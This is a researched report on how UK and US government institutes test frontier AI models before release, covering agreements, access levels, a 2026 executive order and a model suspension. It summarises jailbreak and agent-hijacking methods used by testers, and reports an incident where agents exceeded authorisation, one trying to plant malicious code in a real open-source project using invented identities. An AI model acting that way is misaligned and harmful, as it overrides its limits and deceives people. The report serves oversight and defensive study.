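# Government Testing of Frontier AI Models Before Release, and Whether It Can Keep Pace with New Versions

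## What pre-release government testing is and how it began

In pre-release testing, a government body tests an AI model before the developer offers it to the public. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this work in Britain, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does it in the United States. To find out how well an unreleased model can hack, a tester at UK AISI connects it to software tools and to a target computer system built by colleagues, then instructs it to break in. The model scores by retrieving a hidden string of text, called a "flag", from the target. Longer exercises use a simulated company network. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one that takes 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance, and staff estimate that a human would need 20 hours to do it. The tester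 runs the attack about ten times, with a cap of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and compares the result with those of earlier models. Specialists in biology and chemistry also question the model about laboratory work, and other staff look for ways to make it answer requests it should refuse.

Governments do pre-release testing only on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was originally called, said it could not test every model that companies released. It chose models based on how much computing went into their training and how accessible they were likely to be.

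A capability test measures what a model can do when its protections are off or reduced. A safeguard test measures how well those protections stop people from misusing it. The protections include training the model to refuse certain requests, filters that screen questions and answers, and monitoring after release. Testers want both results because a very capable model's safety depends on its safeguards, whereas a model that can't provide useful information about nerve agents, for example, is harmless in that respect even if its refusals are easy to bypass. UK AISI ran both kinds of test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute tested capability with 95 narrow cyber tasks at four difficulty levels, plus simulated networks. The technology outlet DigitalToday reported that testers took about six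 hours to find a way around the safeguards, after which the model gave dangerous answers to every malicious request they had prepared. OpenAI issued a patch, but a configuration problem kept the testers from confirming that its final version worked.

A low score on a capability test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, tools and enough computing time. Testers rewrite their instructions, give the model extra training on similar tasks, or build software around it so that it can browse, manage files and retry after errors. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, the AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a motivated attacker might. It also warned that testers will overrate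 a model if they tune the set-up on the same tasks they use to score it, so it keeps practice tasks and test tasks separate.

A model's abilities matter for security only to the extent that they add to what people can already do. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the direct way to measure uplift, a trial in which one group attempts a task with the model and a control group attempts it without. The researchers take the gap between the groups as evidence of the model's contribution to real-world risk. In UK AISI's first studies, from 2023, models and web search often gave users broadly the same information. Where the models had an advantage, it was in coaching and troubleshooting, and they were wrong often enough that they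 might have set a novice back. Such trials are slow, and the organisers must find safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. UK AISI therefore uses them mainly to learn what level of ability should cause concern, then tracks that level with cheaper automated tests.

Government tests usually cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons because the possible harm is very large and because security agencies have secret information, which companies lack, about who is trying to do what. State testers can build that information into their tests. UK AISI has also studied persuasion, bias and AI systems that act on their own. CAISI has a narrower brief of "demonstrable risks". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

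The evidence differs between these fields. A tester can let a model attack a working network built for the test and watch whether it gets in. Letting a novice try to make a pathogen would be irresponsible, so biological tests use written questions, harmless laboratory tasks and expert judgement instead. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of an international scientific review, notes substantial uncertainty about how much AI help raises the real risk, given the practical obstacles to producing biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies nevertheless added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

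### Why the testing comes before release

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download a copy, run it privately and train it further, and no one can recall those copies. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight models, points out that users can retrain such a model to get past its developer's safeguards, and that the filters and monitoring a company runs on its own servers do not come with the weights. If a test finds a dangerous ability a week after publication, there is little left to do except prepare for the consequences.

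Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls and users reach them over the internet. The developer can tighten a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model, so a problem found after release does less harm. But people can misuse a hosted model from its first day, and persistent users can get past its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second update of that year, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts. The developer also cannot undo earlier harm, such as the theft of a hospital's records on the day of release.

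Early testing also gives defenders more time to prepare, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, will probably soon match what the best hosted model can do. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of hosted frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An early test of a hosted model thus gives a government a rough date by which hospitals, banks and utilities need to have fixed their software, and each month of delay in testing shortens the little time they have.

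Testing after release is still useful because outsiders keep inventing new ways to get more capability out of a model. UK AISI has always tested models both before and after release.

### What counts as a version

Developers release a model in many versions, so "before release" does not refer to a single event. The changes from one version to the next are also of quite different kinds.

The largest change between versions is a new base model, which the developer trains from the start, usually with more computing power or better methods. Testers can rely on little of what they learned about the old model. Further training of an existing model looks like a smaller change, but it can matter a good deal. The developer trains the existing weights on more material, perhaps to improve programming or correct bad habits. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in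 new AISI tests*, reported that UK AISI had examined two checkpoints (saved states of a model's training) a month apart, both named Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one completed a simulated attack that the earlier one had failed every time.

A developer may also change a model without altering its weights, by connecting it to web search, letting it read longer documents, or offering a service through which customers can train it for their own purposes. UK AISI listed all of these in 2024 as reasons to test again. The developer may also change the safeguards. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different protections: Fable, for the public, declines high-risk cybersecurity and life-science requests or passes them to other models, while Mythos, for vetted organisations, is more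 permissive. The results of a capability test on either should therefore apply to both, but a safeguard test of Fable would not show how Mythos's safeguards perform.

Testers therefore can't rely on a model's name to identify what they are testing. Developers may use one name for checkpoints that differ sharply in ability, or release products with identical weights under different names. A version may also become more dangerous without any change by its developer, because someone else has published better software for running it.

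### From Bletchley Park to the agreements of May 2026

Government testing of frontier models began as an institution on November 2, 2023, at the close of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced a permanent body, developed from a four-month-old task force, that would test new models before and after release. *Safety Testing* (2023), the summit chair's statement from the same day, records that ten governments, the European Union and ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, recognised the importance of working together on such tests, though the wording was not binding. The new institute described itself as "not a regulator"; it would not certify any model as safe, and it took no responsibility for a company's decision to release. By May 2024, the institute had reported testing one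 frontier model before its deployment.

The United States began by requiring developers of very large models to report to the government. President Biden imposed this duty through Executive Order 14110, signed three days before the British launch, using the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence. Developers had to describe their training runs, say how they protected the weights, and share the results of their own adversarial tests. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The duty did not in itself oblige a company to give officials a model to test. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House later notified Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

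The government gained access to the models through agreements with their developers, which remained in effect after the order ended. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, Britain and the United States had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

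Both institutes then dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI in June. In a U.S. Department of Commerce statement on the American change, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The tone changed more than the task, as CAISI continued to make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, though the White House showed little interest in delaying or blocking releases.

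That changed on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. It was also in talks with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defence.

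The announcement put governments in an awkward position because a private company had decided on its own which organisations would get the model first, based on a danger it had measured itself. UK AISI had early access and could check the claim against tests it had run since 2023. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, therefore presents the episode as a case for independent verification. White House officials had favoured leaving releases to the companies, but they went further than checking the claim and objected when Anthropic proposed to admit about 70 more organisations. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an account from the time, attributes the objection to national security and a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the government as well.

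Some observers thought the alarm was overdone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects their arguments, including that GPT-5.5, which came out within weeks, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This suggests that Anthropic's model was not unique, but it offers governments little reassurance, because it implies that several companies were gaining the ability at once and that one firm's restraint would not contain it.

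On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government had also renegotiated its 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to five developers. Agence France-Presse, in The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release*, called Mythos the "immediate catalyst", and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described a sharp change of approach. The timing supports both accounts, although the Commerce Department did not mention Mythos in its announcement. The politics changed more than the testing itself. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But the White House had begun to care about the results, and within a month the president signed Executive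 Order 14409, which asked developers for a voluntary review period before release.

By then, major models were arriving every few months, with updates in between. Mythos Preview appeared in April, UK AISI had a stronger checkpoint of it by mid-May, Mythos 5 followed in June, and the 5.1 generation went on sale on September 1. In February, UK AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later came in well above that trend. UK AISI's 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for its lightest automated tests, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for the deepest. Can a government test a model thoroughly enough to catch a dangerous ability and still finish before the next version is ready?

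## What developers hand over and what governments give back

What a government can learn about a model before release depends on what the developer supplies and when. CAISI and UK AISI both work through voluntary agreements, mostly memoranda of understanding (written statements of what two parties intend to do). The developer gives early access to its model, and often to parts of its safeguards that customers don't see. In return, it gets a private account of the weaknesses testers found, and sometimes help from people who know more than the company about weapons and hostile states.

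### What the agreements contain

The Commerce Department did not disclose the details of its agreements with the five developers, so most of what the public knows about them comes from one announcement and a few slides. NIST announced on May 5, 2026 that the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, do related research, and test in classified environments. It also described CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing, which should spare companies from dealing with each security agency separately. Slides from a March presentation by NIST (2026) list two more terms. CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence, and the developer waives its terms of service so that testers may try to break the model's protections. Without the waiver, testers would be violating those terms and might lose their accounts. The slides predate the announcement, so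 the current wording may differ.

According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), the Commerce Department had removed the page announcing the agreements by May 11. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's own website. In December the announcement was still missing from NIST's list of the center's news, where CAISI now appears under a newer name, CAISSI. Removing the page didn't cancel the agreements, but it left the public with even less information about them.

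Britain has published more text, but few specifics about testing. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), from DSIT, the government department that houses UK AISI, promises the institute "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models and a fuller exchange of information about emerging risks. It runs for 36 months and is not legally binding. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is even looser, since the cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Neither document mentions testing before release or sets a date by which UK AISI should receive a model.

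The companies' statements fill some of the gap. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models, and would now also share proprietary data and ideas for joint research. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes agreements with the US and UK governments. With CAISI, the company will develop shared datasets and methods for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. With UK AISI, it will study high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. These are research programmes as much as inspections, and a company can take part without promising to submit any particular model.

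### From first notice to release

A test begins when the developer tells the institute that a model is coming. The public terms set no deadline for this notice. Under the 2024 American agreements, NIST expected access to "major new models", but its announcement did not define the phrase, so the developer has some freedom to decide whether an update is major. Executive Order 14409 later added a voluntary review period of up to 30 days, but the older agreements have no public timetable.

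A developer can also decline pre-release testing. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that Anthropic had not explained why. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but that can't be the whole reason, because it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and UK AISI still tested it. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic, but Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that Washington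 alone would end up reviewing frontier models.

If the developer does offer a model, someone has to choose which version to test. An early checkpoint gives testers more time, but the developer may keep training it, so the results may not hold for the finished product. Testing the final version avoids this problem but leaves little time before launch. UK AISI has accepted early versions, and lists a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 among the models it has tested for unwanted behaviour. Testers can also use an early version to prepare for a later one. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user, to learn how the system was built before attacking the version that OpenAI released.

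Developers also have to choose which version of their safeguards to hand over, since they may still be building them when the model is ready. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both institutes several early versions of its filters. Testers could find a weakness before any customer relied on the filter, but the version they tested would change again.

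Next the developer sets up access. For UK AISI, OpenAI built special configurations and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have locked the testers out. The testers then run capability and safeguard tests. In the US, specialists from other agencies may join in. CAISI also has agreements with outside groups, including the research organisations RAND and SecureBio. Such agreements can give CAISI private test questions, which developers are less likely to have used in training.

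The results go to the developer privately. In 2024, NIST said it would work closely with UK AISI on its suggestions for safety improvements. Much of the reporting happens during the test. OpenAI's staff met with UK AISI's about once a week, and Anthropic kept daily channels open with its government testers at critical times. A developer that hears about a flaw early enough can send back a repaired filter for the testers to attack again.

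Developers decide what to do with the findings. NIST wrote in May 2026 that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and no public term lets either institute require a fix or delay a launch. Even when a company fixes a problem, the testers may be unable to confirm that the fix works, as happened with GPT-5.5.

The institute and the developer may or may not publish anything afterward. For OpenAI's o1, the two governments published both a summary and a technical report. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the model's release date as December 5, 2024, and UK AISI posted its notice of the evaluation on December 18. Customers therefore had the model for almost two weeks before they could read the governments' findings.

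Most American results have stayed private. NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some before release and some after, but did not name the models or say how many evaluations came before release. The model assessments on CAISI's public list since 2025 concern Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whose developers have no such agreement to protect. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. UK AISI, by contrast, has published results under its own name for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

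Testing continues after release, and some of the most useful findings come then. CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent by continuing to probe it, and government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's filters before and after launch.

### How deep the access goes

"Access" can mean anything from a customer's login to a full copy of the model. The table lists the main levels. Its last column includes only what developers or governments have made public, so a company may have granted more than the table shows.

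| Level of access | What a tester can learn | What the developer risks | Has a developer granted it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary interface | What a customer can do with all safeguards on | Little beyond bad publicity | Yes. CAISI attacked the released ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI |
| Early checkpoint | What the model can do while there is still time to change it | A leak about an unreleased product, or a finding that later training makes out of date | Yes. The AI Security Institute tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 |
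| Version with reduced safeguards | How capable the model is when it doesn't refuse | Theft or an accident involving a model with little to restrain it | Yes. Developers "frequently" provide such models to CAISI, according to NIST |
| Visible reasoning (the working a model writes out before it answers) | Why an attack succeeded or failed, and whether the model suspects a test | Rivals could use the reasoning to train their own models | In part. OpenAI showed UK AISI the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse |
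| Fine-tuning (further training by the tester) | Whether a little extra training removes refusals or brings out hidden ability | A dangerous variant, and clues about how the developer trains | Neither company lists it in its 2025 account |
| Internal documents | How the safeguards work and where they have failed before | A leaked guide to the weak points | Yes. Anthropic shared designs, known weaknesses and detailed content rules |
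| Weights | How the model works inside, and what it does when the developer can't watch or limit the test | Loss of the whole product if someone copies the file | Neither company lists it in its 2025 account |

Deeper access makes testing faster. A tester who has to guess how a filter works may spend days on attacks that could never succeed. Anthropic found that its documents helped government teams target the most likely weak points instead of "searching blindly". It also let the teams see the filters' scores during testing, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close. This help also makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI found some failures that a criminal without the same tools and information would have had much more trouble finding. That is fair, but criminals have months to look and far outnumber government testers.

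The two levels of access that neither company lists, fine-tuning and weights, matter most for open-weight models, because testers would learn little about what retrained copies can do from a version that still refuses harmful requests. The missing access is less serious for a hosted model, as long as nobody steals the weights and the developer doesn't sell a fine-tuning service.

Access to a model with reduced safeguards carries a risk for everyone, as UK AISI found in summer 2026. To measure the full abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the institute had disabled some of their cybersecurity safeguards and connected them to the internet. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had not explicitly told the models what they were forbidden to do online. Ticong reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those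 actions. In one case, an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge, who refused to accept it. Investigators found no real-world harm. The institute stopped the tests, isolated the affected systems and shut off access to the models the same day.

Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. A few weeks later it refused to share Mythos 5.1, but it has given no reason, so it is unclear whether the incident played a part. The incident shows that a developer has to trust the tester's computers as well as the tester's discretion. On October 1 the institute published an account of the security changes it had made and the work still to do.

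### What governments give back

In return, a company benefits from security agencies' secret knowledge of threats. Microsoft says it works with the two institutes partly because testing for national security risks requires expertise that only governments and their agencies have.

In the United States, much of that expertise comes through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of federal agencies that CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records its founding in November 2024. The first members were the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Defense (including the National Security Agency, or NSA), Homeland Security, and Energy (including ten national laboratories). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Each lends specialists and equipment, so a small office can use a nuclear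 laboratory's physicists for a test without employing them. Together the agencies design tests and attack models in fields that include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities.

Some of this work has to happen in classified settings, meaning rooms and computer networks reserved for people with security clearance. A question about weapon design may itself be secret, since it can reveal what the government knows or fears. Cleared testers can ask it in these settings and compare the model's answer with secret records. NIST did not explain how a model gets onto such a network. If the network has no internet connection, someone must install a copy of the model's weights on it, so classified testing could require the access that developers have most reason to refuse.

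A secret finding helps a company only if officials can turn it into something that employees without security clearances can use, such as a jointly built filter. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, on a classifier, a program that flags conversations with signs of nuclear misuse. The company has used it on real Claude conversations, where early data suggest that it performs well, and planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body.

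The taskforce also aims to pass findings back to national security agencies "for use in their mission space", according to NIST. A security agency could use a report on a model's hacking ability to warn hospitals or to plan its own operations. The NSA, for example, spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Developers that submit a model for a safety check therefore also give the state an early look at a tool it might use.

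### Protecting trade secrets

Companies that give outsiders access to an unreleased model have reason to worry about leaks, and the public terms offer only modest reassurance. The American agreements provide for confidential sharing of results. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind requires both sides to follow data protection law and to make a separate agreement before they process personal data, but it has no clause on trade secrets. It does allow for separate binding agreements, which would presumably include any confidentiality contract. Under the memorandum, taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for government work. This should keep a firm from gaining favour by granting access or losing contracts by refusing it.

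The developer's strongest protection is probably the practical one of keeping the model on its own computers. The developer can then decide which safeguards to switch off, watch what the testers do and end their access at any time. This is somewhat awkward for independent testers, who may not want the company they are examining to watch them work.

### How the two governments share the work

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access and findings, and exchange staff. They have not published a rule for dividing the work, but their tests suggest two approaches. With OpenAI in 2025, CAISI examined the computer security of ChatGPT Agent, while UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse. With Anthropic, both attacked the same family of filters. Splitting the subjects lets the institutes test more with the same staff time, but when both test the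 same safeguards, one team may catch what the other missed.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) combines UK AISI's 32-step test on a simulated company network with CAISI's comparison of American and Chinese models over time. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The institutes published the assessment on July 23, a week after the model went online and four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

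The test was quick, but limited access made it shallower. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests. They based its overall cyber score on a single set of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for the other models. The testers had disabled the safeguards surrounding the American models in the comparison to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably did little to lower its score.

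Joint testing still depends on each developer's consent. The promise to share access did not get UK AISI an early look at Mythos 5.1.

### The safeguard tests of 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes, and these remain among the most detailed public descriptions of what happens in such a test. Both companies have an interest in showing that their products improved. However, UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and NIST also endorsed the accounts.

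In July, CAISI found two traditional security flaws in the software around ChatGPT Agent's model. Its team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but later combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

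A specialist in only software security or only machine learning might have missed this attack, because each half looked harmless or incomplete on its own. CAISI's team included both kinds of expert, and they used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. The testers had learned how the system worked through early access, but they did not find the flaws before OpenAI released the product. OpenAI then fixed them quickly.

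UK AISI's work on biological misuse took longer. It began in May 2025 and was still under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models with some refusals removed, its internal rules on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off individual protections on request so the testers could attack the rest one at a time. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a system to answer a range of forbidden requests instead of one.

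UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described attacks that could evade the monitors. Others described flaws in how OpenAI had assembled the product, which let harmful material pass in or out unchecked. OpenAI changed its software, corrected how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters, and UK AISI then attacked the system again. OpenAI did not say how long each repair took. UK AISI judged that, by the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and that anyone developing one would set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably ban the account before they finished.

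Anthropic gave the institutes models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so that testers could develop an attack on an undefended model and then adapt it to stronger defences. They mainly targeted Constitutional Classifiers, the company's filters for spotting jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past early versions of the filters with hidden instructions, false claims about the conversation, and several ways of disguising or splitting up a harmful request. They also built a program that improved a weak attack step by step until it became a universal jailbreak.

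Anthropic patched the simpler weaknesses. One attack exposed a more basic fault, so the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that method. It was still using the automatically improved attack to strengthen its defences when it published. Anthropic gave no repair times, so the only firm figure from either company is OpenAI's one business day. That figure is for two software flaws and is not a reliable guide to how quickly a company can fix a filter that needs retraining or redesign.

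The improvements were real, but later models were still vulnerable. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Two months later its testers also bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards.

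## The American review of 2026 and the releases it delayed or cleared

No public term of CAISI's agreements lets it delay a release. But in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models off the market for 19 days, and later that month it persuaded OpenAI to postpone the public launch of GPT-5.6. President Trump had just signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a regular procedure for reviewing models. Agencies were still writing that procedure when both cases began, so officials and companies improvised.

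### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order in private on June 2, 2026, after rejecting a stricter draft. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, the draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. AI companies objected that this would slow them down while Chinese competitors faced no such rule. Trump cancelled a planned signing ceremony on May 21 over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

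*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which sets out the review in section 3, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and setting the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

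Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test that model for biological risks under its own agreement with the developer, but a bad result would not bring the model under the order.

A developer can ask the government whether the voluntary framework covers a model still in development. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and officials can also work together to choose these partners, which are organisations that get a covered model before general release, for example to find and repair weaknesses in a power grid's software.

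The 30 days therefore run before release to trusted partners, not before public release, as many press accounts, including The Next Web's, describe. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on July 1. Under the order, it could give the government access from June 1. Public release might follow the banks' access by a week or by three months, because the order sets no interval between the two. The order also doesn't limit how long the NSA may take to decide whether a model is covered. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the text.

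The order is vague about what the government should do with its access. Section 3 does not list tests for the 30 days, set a pass mark, or require anyone to report findings to the developer or fix the problems testers find. Other provisions suggest that testing was only part of the purpose. Section 2 directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. On June 5, Trump also signed a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

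The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that agencies must pay for this work from existing budgets. It also warns that the review could miss dangerous models if developers do not take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review period is too short.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. A developer couldn't sue to enforce the disclaimer, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. The disclaimer also applies only to section 3, so it doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

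### What is known of the August framework

The White House announced on Monday, August 3, that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not release the text. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with selected companies. People briefed on those meetings described the framework to reporters, so its reported contents are second-hand and may be incomplete.

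Axios' *Scoop*, an account of the August 4 meetings, reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. The lack of definitions matters more for AI than for most products because a model that led the field in May may be fairly ordinary by September. A company just behind the leaders can't easily tell whether it needs to prepare for a review. The NSA's cyber threshold might settle the question, but it is classified too, and officials share it only "as appropriate".

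The framework excludes open models and expressly places no restrictions on them after release. This exclusion is hard to defend on risk alone, because publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but it makes some practical sense. Closed models have usually reached dangerous abilities first, and Chinese companies, which make many of the best open-weight models, were unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

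The framework includes precautions against theft and leaks of covered models. The government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log each person's access in detail. These rules should reassure developers worried about losing their most valuable product. They could also slow testing, since limiting access leaves fewer people to attack the model.

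Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. This makes the test results more likely to hold for the released product, but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

A group of administration officials would conduct the review, with no single office in charge. As of August 7, companies still had basic questions about how to start a review, how long it would take, and what the government hoped to learn from it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, a question that matters to Britain.

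### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, eight weeks before the framework existed. They were the same model with different safeguards, as were the 5.1 versions that followed in September. Fable was for the public, and Mythos was for selected partners in Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which an unnamed official said the administration had at some point tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

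At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a directive under the government's export control powers, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Quartz reported roughly 90 minutes' notice, while Anthropic said the order took effect immediately.

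The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Prompted this way, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Officials apparently feared that the same method would give the public the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos's vetted users.

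The unnamed official described another concern, saying the model had to remain locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could repair a gap in Fable's filters, but it could do little about weak government computers except wait. If both concerns were real, even a perfect filter might not have satisfied everyone involved.

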